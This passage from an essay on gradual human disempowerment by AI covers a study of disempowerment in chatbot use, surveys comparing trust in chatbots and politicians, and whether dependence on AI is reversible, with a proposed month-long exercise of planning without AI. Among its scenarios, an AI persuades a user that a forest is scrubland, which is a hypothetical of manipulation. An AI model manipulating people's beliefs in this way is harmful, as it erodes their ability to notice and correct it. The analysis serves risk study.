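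Anthropic studied its own product, using its own models as raters, and two of the four researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. More importantly, the study measures something different from the loss of influence that paper describes. Sharma and colleagues don't count deference or lost skills as disempowering in themselves. A sailor who relies on GPS and forgets how to steer by the stars can still go where she wants. By the study's definition, the villager wouldn't be disempowered as long as she had accurate beliefs and acted on her own values, even if no official ever listened to her. Low rates of harm in private conversations are therefore weak evidence about whether people would keep their influence over governments.

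### Trust in chatbots and politicians

Surveys cover politics more directly, but reports differ on what one result means. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. According to Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025), 58% is instead the share who trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, compared with 28% who trusted elected officials to do so. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, which describes a round with 1,052 participants, also reports a difference of 30%. If Project Liberty's reading is right, the share who trusted their chatbot but not their officials could be between 30% and 58%, depending on how many people trusted both.

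In surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, 37% of respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that agreement rose slightly in each of three rounds between March and August 2025, with about 1,000 people in each. Respondents trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots. Following a chatbot instead of a politician would also mean relying on the company that makes it, and only about 34% of respondents trusted those companies, while 55% trusted the chatbots.

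A British survey of more than 2,000 adults was less favourable. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports that 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, and that 41% thought AI was dangerous and the public sector shouldn't use it. The surveys don't necessarily conflict, because people may like a chatbot whose advice they can ignore and still object to an AI that decides whether they receive a benefit. Low trust in politicians also makes almost any alternative look good, and people can say that AI might decide better without agreeing to obey it.

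### Dependence that people can undo

People already depend on experts they can't check and, like the manufacturer in Hayek's tin example, on markets they don't understand. Depending on them gives people more choices than relying only on what they can check themselves.

Good AI advice could do the same. A villager who can't afford a lawyer or an engineer could use AI to understand the reactors' safety report and write an objection. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests, and argues that refusing to hand decisions to an aligned and more competent AI could be a grave mistake. Sharma and colleagues describe what might go wrong when someone who wants to protect a forest asks an AI to write her comment on a plan to clear it. She can correct the comment if it misstates her position, but she might see nothing to correct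 if the same AI had also persuaded her that the forest was scrubland.

People usually depend on others who need something from them or share their risks. A baker needs customers, a doctor can lose patients to another doctor, and a pilot is on the same plane as the passengers. An AI-run company that bought from machines and sold to machines would not need the people around it. How much people rely on a system therefore matters less than what they could do if it began to treat them badly. They would need to notice the problem, have an alternative, and still control something that the system or its owners needed.

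Companies that want to return to human review might also need to act together. Suppose the change would cost each of ten power companies 2% of its profits if they all made it, but would bankrupt any company that made it alone. A law could solve this by binding all ten. So a country can reverse its companies' dependence on AI as long as its government still answers to the public. If the government itself can't act without AI, no higher authority can step in, which is a reason to be more cautious about handing over political decisions than commercial ones.

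Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking growing dependence on AI by measuring AI's share of the economy separately from that of labour and capital, and by counting how many major company decisions are made mainly by AI. These measures could show dependence growing, but not when it became irreversible.

The energy ministry could test that more directly by planning without its AI for one month a year. If the system saves €1 billion a year, the exercise would cost roughly €83 million in lost savings, plus the cost of any mistakes the planners made. It would keep the planners' skills in use and show whether they were getting worse. If ministers cancelled the exercise because a month without the system would risk blackouts, they would know they could no longer safely refuse its advice. The exercise wouldn't show whether the ministry could leave a supplier that wanted to keep it as a customer.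 Engin and colleagues warn that a state which governs with AI but depends on privately controlled computing and data has secured neither the ability nor the legitimacy to govern.
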